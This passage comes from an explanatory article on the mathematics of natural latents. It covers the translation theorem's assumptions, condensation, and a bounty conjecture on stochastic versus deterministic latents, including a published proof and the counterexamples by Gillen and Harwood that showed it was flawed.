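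Even this weaker guarantee needed an extra assumption. Alice's model gives the distribution of her latent given the data, and Bob's model does the same for his, but neither specifies how the two latents are related. Wentworth and Lorell had to assume that the latents are independent given the data, an assumption they called the "pesky independent latents condition".

Without it, the theorem can fail, as in the following example. Let X1 and X2 be two independent fair coins. Alice's latent is a third coin, independent of both, which makes it an exact stochastic natural latent, though a useless one. Bob's latent records whether Alice's coin matches X1. By itself, Bob's latent is also pure noise, so X1 and X2 are still independent given its value. But the two latents together determine X1. Given Bob's latent, Alice's therefore provides one bit of information about the observables, whereas the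 theorem says it should provide none.

Alice can make the extra assumption true by redrawing her latent from its distribution given the data, using new random numbers that Bob's latent can't depend on. The guarantee then applies to the redrawn latent, not to her original one. The assumption already holds if the data determine her latent, because no randomness is left for the two latents to share.

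The deterministic version avoids both problems. Wentworth and Lorell had known it was tidier but worried it was less general. They switched when they thought they had proved that no generality would be lost, but that proof later turned out to be invalid. The translation theorem doesn't depend on that proof, so it still holds for anyone who has a deterministic natural latent. But the switch left it uncertain how often such a latent exists.

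### Observers who almost agree

The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob's predictions about the observables match exactly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, June 2024) showed that the guarantee can fail badly when those predictions differ.

His example is a channel that carries a random million-bit message. X1 is the message sent and X2 is the message received. They are identical if the channel works and unrelated if it is broken. Alice is almost certain that it works, and Bob is almost certain that it is broken. Each gives the other view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵.

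The KL divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, tiny compared with the million-bit message. Alice can use the message sent as her latent. Under her predictions, it is natural to within about a billionth of a bit, because the message received almost certainly reveals it. Bob can use a constant, which is equally close to natural under his predictions, because he expects the two ends to have nothing in common. Alice's latent therefore contains a million bits of information about the observables, while Bob's contains none. With longer messages and smaller doubts, Wentworth could make both latents as close to natural as he liked while the difference in their information grew exponentially with the divergence.

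The 50-bit disagreement is large, since Alice and Bob expect opposite things to happen, but the average can easily be made much smaller. Suppose a message goes out on only one day in a thousand, and both ends of the channel show which days those are. The average divergence is then 0.05 bits per day, and the two latents still differ by an average of 1,000 bits.

Some readers doubted that this was a defect in the theory. One pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can completely change how researchers think about the brain, so a few bits of evidence should sometimes have large effects. Another suggested that a realistic observer would keep the two hypotheses separate, with different latents for each.

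The second suggestion works well in this example. Suppose Alice and Bob both define their latent as the message if the two ends match, and as a blank if they don't. Each end alone determines this latent to within 10⁻¹³ bits, under either person's predictions, and it leaves almost no shared information unexplained. Alice expects it to contain a message and Bob expects a blank, but they mean the same thing by it. They can therefore share a latent despite their disagreement, but the natural latent conditions don't single it out, so Alice and Bob could each satisfy the conditions with latents that don't correspond.

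Wentworth considered requiring both observers to construct their latents by resampling the two ends of the channel. He found that what a given value implies about the observables would then differ between them by only about 100 bits, instead of a million. In July 2024 he proved a general bound of this kind, but it gets worse as the number of variables grows, and he called it mediocre. A follow-up that August, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, considered a latent that stays natural however one changes the weights in a mixture of distributions. Such a latent is approximately natural for each distribution separately. The message-or-blank latent comes close to this standard, since its errors are at most about one bit whatever the odds that the channel works.

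*Minimal motivation of natural latents* describes tiny mixtures as the main remaining loophole in the translation argument, but notes that observers who make different predictions can settle the matter by experiment. Here a single transmission would be enough, because Bob will conclude that the channel works if the ends match, and Alice will conclude that it is broken if they don't. Experiments are harder to arrange when the disagreement is about rare or distant events.

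### Observers who divide the data differently

The assumption that Alice and Bob use the same X1 and X2 matters just as much. Suppose a gambler rolls a red die and a blue die 1,000 times each in the morning, and again in the afternoon. If X1 is the morning's rolls and X2 the afternoon's, the natural latent is the biases of both dice. If X1 is the red rolls and X2 the blue ones, the observables share no information and the natural latent is a constant. Alice and Bob could therefore agree on the probability of every roll but find different natural latents if they grouped the rolls differently.

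The size of the groups also matters. If each roll is a separate observable, mediation still holds, but one roll reveals very little about the bias, so the bias is no longer a deterministic natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell advise combining many small observations into a few large groups, which also gives better error bounds.

The theorem allows any division of the observations on which the observers agree, and Wentworth and Lorell usually imagine observables that are separated in space or time. Two observers could reasonably arrive at the same division by using physical separation, but the mathematics does not require them to. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is meant to explain why minds converge, it also has to explain why they divide up their observations in the same way.

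### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation takes a different approach to the same problem. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (March 2026) explains how the two theories are connected.

A natural latent is a single variable that relates all the observables, while a condensation can have a separate latent for every group of observables. For example, one latent might contribute to X1 and X2 but not to X3. Each observable in a condensation must be exactly recoverable from the latents that contribute to it.

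Eisenstat scores a model on every set of observables. The score for a set is the sum of the entropies of all the latents that contribute to any observable in it, with each latent's entropy conditioned on the latents for larger groups that contain its own group. This score is at least the joint entropy of the observables in the set. A good condensation gets close to this lower bound for every set at once.

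The post illustrates this with 36 points on a plane, grouped into four clusters that form two pairs. One model generates the points in order, each from all the earlier ones. It scores perfectly on the full set but badly on the last point alone, because every earlier point contributed to it. Another model has latents for the centres of each cluster and each pair. It scores fairly well on both small and large sets, because even a single point gives a good idea of where its cluster is.

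Condensation has its own agreement theorem. Suppose two models of the same observables both achieve the minimum score on every set. For any group of observables, take that group's latent together with the latents for all larger groups that include it. This bundle in one model is a function of the corresponding bundle in the other. If the scores are slightly above the minimum, some information may have ended up in neighbouring latents, and recovering it requires a larger bundle. Like the translation theorem, this theorem applies to models that already agree on the distribution of the observables and on how to divide them.

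Suppose there are two observables, X1 and X2. Let Λ be the latent for both, and let each observable be its own private latent. The score for X1 alone is H(Λ) + H(X1|Λ), which exceeds the minimum by H(Λ|X1), one of the deterministic redundancy errors. The score for X1 and X2 together exceeds the minimum by I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ|X1,X2), where the first term is the mediation error. A good deterministic natural latent therefore gives a good condensation, and the uniqueness of natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's agreement theorem.

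With three or more observables, condensation can describe structure that a single natural latent can't. Biased dice again serve as an example, as in *Research directions in condensation*. Suppose three notebooks all contain long runs of rolls from a red die, and the first two also contain rolls from a blue one. A mediator for all three notebooks has to include the blue die's bias, because the first two notebooks share it. But the third notebook contains no information about the blue die, so no variable can be both a good mediator and a good redund. A condensation has one latent for the red die, shared by all three notebooks, and another for the blue die, shared by the first two.

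Combining those two latents gives a natural latent in a weaker sense that Wentworth and Lorell also used. Any two of the notebooks are enough to estimate both biases, so the information is still available if any one notebook is lost, even though a single notebook may not contain all of it.

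## The first bounty: does a stochastic natural latent imply a deterministic one?

On 21 April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that a good stochastic natural latent implies a good deterministic one. They conjectured that if a latent over X1 and X2 satisfies mediation and both stochastic redundancy conditions, each with an error of at most ε, then some latent, possibly a different one, satisfies the deterministic conditions to within roughly ε.

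By "roughly" they meant within a small fixed factor. They would accept 2ε or 3ε, and anything much larger would be a judgement call. The bound had to shrink to zero along with ε, though they might allow a leftover error that becomes negligible per system across many systems. It also had to hold for large errors, not only as an approximation near zero. A counterexample could earn part of the money, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out anything similar. The proof could be as informal as those in their own posts.

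The problem is hard because the factor must be fixed. A constant latent has no redundancy errors and a mediation error of I(X1;X2), the information the observables share, so a deterministic natural latent always exists if errors that large are allowed.

### Why they wanted a proof

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* explains that the deterministic version has shorter proofs and better error bounds. But its generality was in doubt, because the hidden variables in a realistic model usually stay somewhat uncertain even given all the data.

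Suppose the conjecture holds with some factor C, and Alice has a stochastic natural latent with errors of at most ε. Then there is also a deterministic natural latent with errors of at most Cε. By the translation theorem, anyone whose own latent mediates with an error of δ has at most δ + 2Cε bits of uncertainty about the deterministic latent. Alice's original latent is also a mediator, so it nearly determines the deterministic one. Her stochastic latent would therefore consist of a deterministic natural latent plus some extra detail or noise.

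The conjecture also had a possible use in data analysis. The stochastic conditions treat X1, X2 and Λ alike, because each must make the other two independent. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the August 2025 post whose proof turned out to be invalid, points out that this makes stochastic natural latents fairly easy to find in a dataset. A researcher can look for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. If the conjecture is true, a nearly deterministic relationship underlies every such triple, and the researcher can try to compute it.

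### The exact case

When all the errors are zero, the conjecture is true and the proof is short:

1. By the redundancy conditions, either observable alone gives the same odds on Λ as both together. So if the values x1 and x2 can occur together, P[Λ|X1=x1] = P[Λ|X2=x2].
2. List the possible values of X1 in one column and those of X2 in another, and draw a line between any two values that can occur together. Values joined by a line give the same odds on Λ, and so do values joined by a path of several lines.
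3. Call each connected group of values a block, and let B be the block's label. Every value belongs to exactly one block, so X1 alone determines B, and so does X2. Both deterministic redundancy errors are therefore zero.
4. Every pair of values within a block gives the same odds on Λ. Once we know the block, learning Λ therefore tells us nothing more about X1 and X2.
5. By mediation, X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. Learning the block as well only restricts X1 to one set of values and X2 to another, which can't make them dependent. They are therefore independent given B and Λ, and by step 4 they are independent given B alone.

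The block label is therefore an exact deterministic natural latent, whatever noise the original latent contained.

Karakasis and Saad (2026) give an example of blocks in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*. Two systems from different manufacturers watch the same road intersection and label what they see. When one reports a car, the other reports either a sedan or an SUV. "Car" can occur with either of those labels, so all three are in one block, which we could call light vehicles. The other blocks are heavy vehicles and people. Each system can work out the block from its own label.

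Information theorists had long known this structure. According to Karakasis and Saad, Wyner described it in his 1975 paper and credited it to M. Kaplan. Steps 1 to 3 use only the redundancy conditions, and their conclusion is part of the double Markov lemma. Hayashi and Zhao (2026), in *Sufficient Algebras for Conditional Double Markovity*, state the lemma and build the label from the same kind of graph. Banerjee and Griffith (2015), in *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information*, add mediation and show that a latent satisfying all three conditions exists exactly when the observables are independent given the block label. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (2023) concerns the closely related fact that two people who each see one observable can separately extract all of the mutual information between the observables only if the distribution has this form.

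Researchers had also loosened Gács and Körner's definition of common information in two ways that resemble the two kinds of redundancy. Karakasis and Saad describe work by Salamatian and colleagues, who allow a function of one observable to be slightly uncertain given the other. Kleinman and colleagues instead require only that the shared variable have the same distribution given either observable, which allows noise.

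The exact proof depends on some combinations having a probability of exactly zero. If every combination is possible, however unlikely, the lines connect everything into a single block and its label is a constant. With small errors, two values joined by a line give odds on Λ that are only similar on average, rather than identical, and the small differences can add up along a path. We could try erasing the rarest lines and using the blocks that remain, but for some distributions there is no obvious choice of which lines to erase.

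### Thirty-two biased coins

A reader who responded to the bounty proposed an example that shows the difficulty. A bag holds 32 coins, and their chances of landing heads rise in equal steps from 0 to 1. Each coin has a five-digit binary label, from 00000 to 11111. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it in two batches of 200. X1 and X2 are the numbers of heads in the first and second batches.

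The label is an exact mediator, but one batch doesn't determine it. Near the middle of the range, neighbouring coins differ by an average of about 6.5 heads per batch, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 7. A count of 100 heads therefore narrows the label down to a handful of neighbours. As the count rises, the likely labels change gradually, with no gap to separate one block from the next.

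The reader suggested keeping only the label's first digit, which shows whether the coin favours heads. We can nearly always work out this digit from either batch. Wentworth replied that the digit leaves too much of the correlation unexplained. If we know only that the coin favours heads and see 190 heads in the first batch, we still expect about 190 in the second. The table gives the approximate errors, in bits, for each number of leading digits.

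| Digits kept | Mediation error | Deterministic redundancy errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 0 and 0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| All 5 | 0 | 1.7 and 1.7 |

The last digits of the label help explain the correlation, but the tosses don't determine those digits. The stochastic conditions count only the uncertainty that the other batch would remove, and under them the full label has redundancy errors of about 0.45 bits each.

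Keeping three digits is a good compromise. The largest error is then about 0.6 bits, not much worse than 0.45, and the total is about 1.6 bits, compared with 0.9 for the full label under the stochastic conditions. Proving the conjecture this way would require showing that every distribution allows a similar compromise. Wentworth thought this was a good approach. Another commenter pointed out that the number of tosses matters. With a million tosses per batch, neighbouring coins would differ by about 32,000 heads and chance would move the count by at most about 500, so the example would be almost exact.

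### Two noisy copies

For some distributions, every deterministic latent is strictly worse than the best stochastic one. A simple example is a fair coin flip and a clerk's record of it that is wrong 11% of the time.

The hidden fair coin from the earlier example explains the whole correlation between the two variables, with a total stochastic error of 0.36 bits. Each variable copies the coin with error probability a. The copies differ when exactly one is wrong, which has probability 2a(1 − a). Setting this equal to 0.11 gives a = 0.0584.

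No function of the two observables has a total deterministic error below 0.50 bits. The four possible outcomes can be arranged in a ring (heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–tails, tails–heads) so that neighbours share the value of one observable. If a function takes different values on two neighbours, someone who sees only the shared value can't be sure which value the function takes. The shared value comes up half the time and leaves 0.50 bits of uncertainty about the other observable, so each such change adds 0.25 bits to the redundancy errors. A function that isn't constant must change at least twice around the ring, so its redundancy errors total at least 0.50 bits. A constant function has no redundancy error, but it leaves the 0.50 bits of shared information unexplained.

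| Deterministic latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.50 | 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A copy of the coin | 0 | 0 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Whether both show heads | 0.01 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Whether they agree | 1.00 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The best total is therefore about 1.4 times the hidden coin's. If we compare the largest errors instead, the best function is whether both show heads. Its largest error is 0.25 bits and the hidden coin's is 0.18, so the ratio is again about 1.4.

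The hidden coin may not be the best stochastic latent, because it has no mediation error and allowing a small one might reduce the redundancy error by more. Banerjee and Griffith measure how far a distribution is from the exact block structure by the smallest total stochastic error that any latent can achieve, which they note is hard to compute. In later numerical searches over pairs of binary variables, the largest ratio of the lowest deterministic total error to the lowest stochastic one was about 1.82.

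### Constants and copies in general

Constants and copies are a useful starting point for a proof because they are available as latents for any pair of observables X1 and X2. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen work out the errors of these latents in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. A constant has only a mediation error, I(X1;X2). A copy of X1 has only a redundancy error, H(X1|X2), because X2 may not determine X1. A copy of X2 likewise has an error of H(X2|X1). So there is always a deterministic latent whose largest error is at most the smallest of these three quantities.

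This suggests trying to prove the conjecture by showing that every stochastic latent's error is at least some fixed fraction of the smallest of the three. A constant or a copy would then always be good enough.

A commenter replied with an example in which all three are useless. Let X1 and X2 be strings of 2,000 random bits, with the first 1,000 bits identical in both strings and the rest independent. The common half is an exact deterministic natural latent. But a constant leaves 1,000 bits of shared information unexplained, and a copy of either string includes 1,000 bits that the other string doesn't reveal. A general proof therefore needs a latent that separates what the observables share from what is unique to each.

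### What readers tried

#### Rounding

Several readers tried to generalize the idea of dropping digits. Most latents don't have a convenient numerical label, but every value of Λ gives a probability distribution for X1 and another for X2. One reader proposed dividing the space of possible distributions into small regions and recording only which regions the two distributions are in. Values of Λ that give nearly the same distributions would then usually be merged.

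Rounding can't increase the stochastic redundancy errors, because a function of Λ can't reveal more about an observable than Λ itself does. Wentworth offered a way to limit the increase in mediation error. Let g(Λ) be a rounded version of the distribution that Λ gives for the observables. If the rounding is fine, g(Λ) used directly as a prediction has a small average KL divergence from the original distribution. The best prediction from g(Λ) is at least as good, so the rounded latent retains nearly all of Λ's information about the observables.

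This leaves the harder half of the problem, showing that each observable nearly determines the rounded latent. Rounding to a finer grid preserves more information but creates more boundaries, and near a boundary the data may not show which side Λ is on. The reader hoped to prove that X1 usually narrows the possible distributions to only a few regions. They had worked this out only for the exact case, and stopped because the approximate version looked like too much work. They also gave the idea to Gemini, Google's language model, which didn't produce a proof.

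#### Clustering

Another reader started from the observables, clustering combinations of X1 and X2 that give similar odds on Λ. The new latent is the cluster's label. The label captures approximately what the data imply about Λ, so it should mediate almost as well as Λ does. Redundancy looks plausible too. Once we know X1, learning X2 hardly changes the odds on Λ, so X1 alone should usually identify the cluster.

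Wentworth at first doubted that any function of the observables would work. Knowing the value of such a function rules out some combinations of their values, which he thought could make the KL divergences infinite. A commenter pointed out that this can't happen, because the mediation error compares the true distribution with P[Λ] · P[X1|Λ] · P[X2|Λ], and if any of those factors is zero, the true probability is zero too. Wentworth agreed and said that functions of the observables were probably the right choice after all.

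The reader who proposed clustering tested it on two tosses of a coin whose probability of heads is either k or 1 − k, with both equally likely. This is the same as the hidden coin example, with two copies that are each wrong with probability k. When k is close to zero, the two tosses nearly always match, and a good latent must indicate which coin was tossed. When k is close to one half, the tosses are almost independent, and a constant latent is best. The reader estimated that the best latent changes at about k = 0.08, but couldn't find a clustering rule that would switch there and gave up on an explicit construction.

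The 0.08 figure is where a constant starts to score better than the hidden coin, if we score the hidden coin by its stochastic errors. If we use deterministic errors, as the bounty required, a copy of one toss always scores better than the hidden coin, and a constant starts to score better than the copy at about k = 0.058. So the right rule depends on the scoring as well as the distribution.

The same reader also considered clustering the values of Λ by what they imply about the observables. But many values of Λ might give the same distribution for X2 but different distributions for X1, and all be fairly likely given some value of X1. That value of X1 would then leave the cluster uncertain. The reader argued that the redundancy conditions should make this rare, but didn't derive a bound.

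Someone else asked whether the literature on de Finetti's theorem could help. That theorem shows that if the order of a long sequence of observations doesn't matter, the observations are independent given some latent. The commenter recognized that the theorem derives conditional independence from a symmetry, whereas the bounty is for deriving it from another kind of conditional independence.

#### A possible counterexample

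One commenter looked for a counterexample to the conjecture. In their construction, each observable is the exclusive or (XOR) of a hidden fair bit and a second, biased bit. XOR gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The observables are again two noisy copies of the hidden bit, each wrong 10% of the time, but now their errors are correlated. With probability 0.44 the second copy is right or wrong together with the first, and otherwise its errors are independent.

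The commenter first claimed that the hidden bit made the two copies exactly independent. Another reader pointed out that this was false, because correlated mistakes leave some dependence. The commenter agreed, checked the calculation with new code, and found that the result didn't rely on the claim.

The hidden bit has a mediation error of about 0.089 bits and two stochastic redundancy errors of about 0.091 bits each. The commenter compared the largest of these with the largest deterministic error of several simple latents, including a copy of either observable, the hidden bit itself and various XOR combinations. Every latent's error was more than five times as large, with a copy of either observable at 0.47 bits. This suggested that a bound of 2ε or 3ε might not hold.

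The commenter later tried AND, which is 1 only if both observables are 1. This reduced the ratio to about 2.5, because AND splits the redundancy error equally between the two observables, about 0.24 bits each. No other function can do better for this pair, because the observables are a fair bit and a copy of it that differs 10% of the time, so the ring argument applies again. The example therefore rules out a bound of 2ε for functions of the observables, but not one of 3ε.

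Comparing totals makes the gap much smaller. The hidden bit's stochastic errors add up to 0.27 bits and the best deterministic total is 0.47, a ratio of about 1.7. The total of three errors is between one and three times the largest, so if a fixed factor exists for either the total or the largest error, one also exists for the other. But the two factors can differ by up to a factor of three, which is a large difference when the target is 2ε or 3ε.

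The commenter also ran a random search over similar distributions and reported easily finding ratios above five, even with AND and OR included. These searches compared only a short list of latents, and the commenter had not proved that no other latent would do better. Even a proven ratio of five would not have ruled out a weaker version of the conjecture with a larger constant. Refuting every version would require a family of distributions whose ratios grow without limit.

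The construction did expose a gap in the rounding approach. The hidden bit has only two values, so there are no low-order digits to drop, but it is still a noisy latent that neither observable determines. The commenter concluded that if the conjecture is true, it must be true for a different reason than the one most readers had been trying to use.

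## The August 2025 proof and the error in it

On 22 August 2025, four months after offering the first bounty, Wentworth and Lorell closed it with a proof of their own. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, they argued that whenever a stochastic natural latent has errors of at most ε, some deterministic natural latent has errors of at most 9ε. They had spent most of those four months on the problem and expected nearly all their later work to build on the result. They also edited *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, the announcement of their second bounty, to note that they had claimed the first themselves.

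A reader illustrated the theorem with a bathroom where the temperature affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Once you know the temperature, looking at the mirror adds almost nothing to what you know about your skin. Once you have seen either the mirror or your skin, seeing the other adds almost nothing to what you know about the temperature. The temperature is a stochastic natural latent, not a deterministic one, because you don't know it exactly even after seeing both. According to the theorem, there is another variable that you can nearly determine from either the mirror or your skin. Here it would probably be whether the temperature is in the range that fogs the mirror. Another reader pointed out that this only works if roughly the same temperatures give you goose pimples.

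### Resampling from one observable

Let X1 be the state of your skin, X2 the state of the mirror and Λ the temperature. The proof starts by discarding the temperature and drawing a new one, Λ′, from its distribution given the mirror alone:

P[X1,X2,Λ′] = P[X1,X2] · P[Λ=Λ′|X2]

The draw doesn't use your skin, so I(Λ′;X1|X2) is exactly zero. The other two errors may have grown, and the proof needs a limit on how much. Wentworth and Lorell had published one as a separate lemma, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. According to the lemma, if I(Λ;X1|X2) and I(Λ;X2|X1) are both at most ε, then I(Λ′;X2|X1) is at most 9ε.

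They used the same lemma to limit the mediation error, by looking at the resampled distribution in another way. We would get exactly the same distribution if we kept the original temperature and redrew the state of your skin given the mirror:

P[X1,X2] · P[Λ|X2] = P[X2,Λ] · P[X1|X2]

The stochastic conditions are symmetric in X1, X2 and Λ, so we can apply the lemma with your skin as the latent. This shows that I(X1;X2|Λ′) is also at most 9ε.

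### Merging the latent's values

The resampled latent Λ′ is still noisy. To remove the noise, Wentworth and Lorell considered all latents at least as good as Λ′ on every error and chose a **Pareto optimal** one, meaning that no other latent improves one of its errors without making another worse. I(Λ;X1|X2) must still be zero for the chosen latent, because it was zero for Λ′.

They then used calculus to work out what such a latent looks like. Give each error a weight, and require that no small change to the latent reduces the weighted total. Let α be the weight on I(Λ;X2|X1) and β the weight on the mediation error. If λ and μ are two values of the latent that are both possible given x2, the requirement simplifies to:

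α log(P[λ|x2] / P[μ|x2]) = (α+β) log(P[λ|x1] / P[μ|x1]) − β log(P[λ] / P[μ])

The left side depends only on the mirror and the right side only on your skin. The two sides are equal for every combination of mirror and skin, so both are constant. This means the odds of λ against μ are the same whatever the state of your skin, so X1 has the same distribution given λ as given μ.

Merging λ and μ into a single value then doesn't increase any of the errors. Because the latent depends on X1 only through X2, its mediation error equals I(X1;X2) − I(X1;Λ). Since λ and μ imply the same distribution for X1, merging them doesn't change I(X1;Λ), so the mediation error stays the same. As with rounding, the redundancy errors can't rise either.

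Wentworth and Lorell merged any two values of the latent that were both possible given the same state of X2, and repeated this until no such pairs remained. Each state of X2 is then compatible with only one merged value, so X2 determines the merged latent exactly. Since no uncertainty about the latent remains given both observables, the uncertainty given X1 alone equals I(Λ;X2|X1), which is at most 9ε. The final deterministic latent has one redundancy error of zero, and its other redundancy error and its mediation error are each at most 9ε.

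The argument shows that such a latent exists, but not how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell hadn't noticed the merging structure in their numerical experiments, where optimized latents often lacked it. They found it by manipulating the equations, which became much simpler when they set one error to zero. They thought they had already proved that they could do this without loss of generality. They were also mistaken about that, and the published lemma was meant to supply the missing justification.

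### How the lemma was supposed to work

Intuitively, if your skin and the mirror give nearly the same information about the temperature, then a temperature guessed from the mirror should fit your skin about as well as the real one. The lemma is hard to prove because KL divergence doesn't behave like a distance. The divergence from P to R can be far larger than the sum of the divergences from P to Q and from Q to R, so we can't bound it by adding up small steps.

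For distributions that are nearly the same, however, KL divergence is approximately a squared distance. Wentworth and Lorell tried to reduce every case to that one:

1. **Scale the errors down.** Let Γ equal Λ with probability p, and otherwise equal a constant that Λ never takes. Seeing the constant tells us nothing, so Γ's redundancy errors are exactly p times those of Λ. The same is true of the resampled versions. If the lemma fails for any latent, it therefore also fails for latents with errors as small as we like, and we need only prove it for tiny errors.
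2. **Replace KL divergence with a distance.** When P and Q are close, D(P‖Q) is approximately 2 Σ (√P − √Q)², using natural logarithms. The sum is the squared **Hellinger distance**. If we treat the square roots of the probabilities as coordinates, it is the ordinary squared distance between two points.
3. **Add up the distances.** Go from P[Λ|X2] to P[Λ|X1,X2], then to P[Λ|X1], and finally to P[Λ′|X1]. The original redundancy conditions limit each of the first two steps to √(ε/2) on average. The last step has the same limit, because its endpoints are averages of P[Λ|X1,X2] and P[Λ|X2] over the possible values of X2, and averaging can't move them further apart. The whole journey is therefore at most 3√(ε/2). Squaring and doubling this gives 9ε.

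The factor of nine comes from squaring the number of steps, which is three. Wentworth and Lorell suggested that a more direct two-step route would reduce the factor to four.

A reader found the scaling trick suspicious, commenting that it "feels like magic", but had no specific objection. One of the pair replied by explaining how they found it. They had already worked out the argument with Hellinger distances, since they habitually tried small errors first. Separately, they were studying how large the resampled error could get for a given limit on the original errors, and looked for ways to turn one permitted latent into another. Scaling was nearly the first transformation they tried, and it seemed to extend the small-error argument to every case.

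They also tested the lemma numerically. In a search over many distributions, the largest resampled error was about four times the sum of the two original errors (0.02 against 0.005). When they added the original mediation error to the sum, the ratio fell to about one. They attributed most of the points that looked out of place on their graphs to the optimizer occasionally failing to find the maximum.

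### Why scaling doesn't help

In mid-October Jeremy Gillen reported that he and Alfred Harwood had found a mistake. The approximation in the second step requires the difference between P and Q to be small relative to their size, and scaling doesn't reduce that relative difference.

To see this, write the difference between the square roots as a fraction of √P, so that u = (√P − √Q)/√P. Each outcome's contribution to the KL divergence is then:

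P · (2u + u² + ⅔u³ + …)

The proof keeps the first two terms and drops the rest, which is fine if u is close to zero. Gillen and Harwood considered two distributions over two outcomes. The first outcome has probability zp under P and zq under Q, and the second outcome has whatever probability is left. As z shrinks, both distributions put nearly all their weight on the second outcome, and the difference between their square roots goes to zero. But for the first outcome:

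u = (√(zp) − √(zq)) / √(zp) = 1 − √(q/p)

The z cancels, so u stays the same however small z becomes. The table gives the results for p = 0.5 and q = 0.005, with the divergences in bits.

| z | First outcome under P | First outcome under Q | True KL divergence | Hellinger approximation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.263 | 0.119 | 2.2 |
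| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.0261 | 0.0117 | 2.2 |

The divergence becomes very small, but the approximation never improves. For comparison, if the first outcome has probability 0.5 under P and 0.49 under Q, the approximation is accurate to within 0.01%.

Wentworth and Lorell first responded that the mistake might not be fatal, because the whole series is multiplied by P, which goes to zero, so the third-order term goes to zero as well. It does, but the terms they kept go to zero at the same rate, so the dropped terms remain just as large relative to them. After studying the counterexample and the mathematics, they agreed that the approximation only holds when Q/P is close to one, and that their construction doesn't ensure this.

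The scaling in the lemma shows this even more clearly than the illustration. Going from Λ to Γ multiplies the probability of each of Λ's values by the same factor in both distributions being compared, and the constant has the same probability in both. The KL divergence and its Hellinger approximation therefore shrink by exactly the same factor. If the approximation is wrong by a factor of two for Λ, it is equally wrong for every scaled-down version of Λ.

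With natural logarithms, the squared Hellinger distance is never greater than the KL divergence, so small redundancy errors guarantee small distances, and adding those distances is valid. The error is in the last step, which converts the total distance back into a KL divergence, because the divergence can be larger than the distance by any factor. If an outcome is rare under P and ten billion times rarer under Q, the true divergence can be 11 times the approximation.

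### The counterexamples

Gillen and Harwood had also found a counterexample to the lemma, which showed that the gap in the proof could not be fixed. In the counterexample, the resampled error was more than 10 times the larger of the two original errors, while the lemma allowed a factor of nine. In one of their stronger examples, the resampled error was more than 9.77 times the largest of all three original errors, including the mediation error. It was 3.39 times the sum of those errors, well above the factor of one that the earlier graph had suggested.

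No fixed constant can make the lemma true, because the ratio of the resampled error to the sum of the two original redundancy errors can be arbitrarily large. Lorell helped to strengthen the counterexamples into a family that shows this. As the smallest probabilities in the family go to zero, the ratio approaches 5(r+1)/11, where r is a number we can choose freely. This limit is 10 when r is 21 and 1,000 when r is 2,199.

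A fire alarm gives a simpler example of the same failure. A fire occurs with probability s and always sets off the alarm. A false alarm also occurs with probability s. Let X1 be whether there is a fire, X2 whether the alarm sounds, and Λ a copy of X1. The mediation error is zero, and the only redundancy error comes from inferring Λ from X2. When the alarm sounds, fire and no fire are equally likely, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The alarm sounds with probability 2s, so the error is 2s bits.

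Now resample the latent given the alarm. If the alarm is silent, Λ′ is "no fire". If it sounds, Λ′ is the result of a fair coin toss. Consider someone who knows that there is no fire. Before learning about the alarm, they think there is only about an s/2 chance that Λ′ is "fire", but if the alarm sounds, the chance jumps to one half. These jumps are rare, but each is worth about log₂(1/s) bits when Λ′ does turn out to be "fire". For small s, the new redundancy error is about:

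I(Λ′;X2|X1) ≈ (s/2) · log₂(1/s) + 0.22s

Dividing by the original 2s gives a ratio of about ¼ log₂(1/s) + 0.11. The ratio is 2.6 if the probability of a fire is one in a thousand, 5.1 if it is one in a million and 10.1 if it is one in a trillion, and it grows without limit as fires become rarer. The lemma assumes every combination of values is possible, but we can give the missing combinations a negligible probability without noticeably changing these numbers.

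Adding the mediation error to the comparison doesn't help, because the original latent has none. The resampled latent's mediation error equals its new redundancy error, since given the alarm, Λ′ and X1 are independent and have the same distribution. The two 9ε limits in the main proof therefore fail together.

*Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, October 2025) proves a version of the lemma using a different measure of error. A commenter on it suggested a general reason why the earlier version fails. The lemma's conditions are averages over the original distribution, but its conclusion is an average over the resampled one. A combination of values that almost never occurs in the original distribution contributes almost nothing to the original errors, however badly the distributions disagree about it. In the example, "no fire"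 never occurs with a latent value of "fire" before resampling, but afterwards the two occur together in half of all false alarms.

### How Gillen and Harwood found the mistake

Gillen and Harwood were working on natural latents in a project with Dovetail, an alignment research group, partly to get practice with the proofs. They had planned to try for the bounty themselves, but Wentworth and Lorell published their proof just before the project started. Gillen and Harwood instead went through the proof, looking for ways to improve its bound. They spent about 20 hours on it before finding the flaw, and several more days making sure it was real.

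The first sign of an error in the proof was a numerical result. Before trying to prove a tighter bound, they wanted evidence that one was true, but their program found cases that violated even the published bound. By then they had worked through the whole proof and felt confident about every step. One of the two was sure the violations came from a rounding error and spent a full day looking for it in the code.

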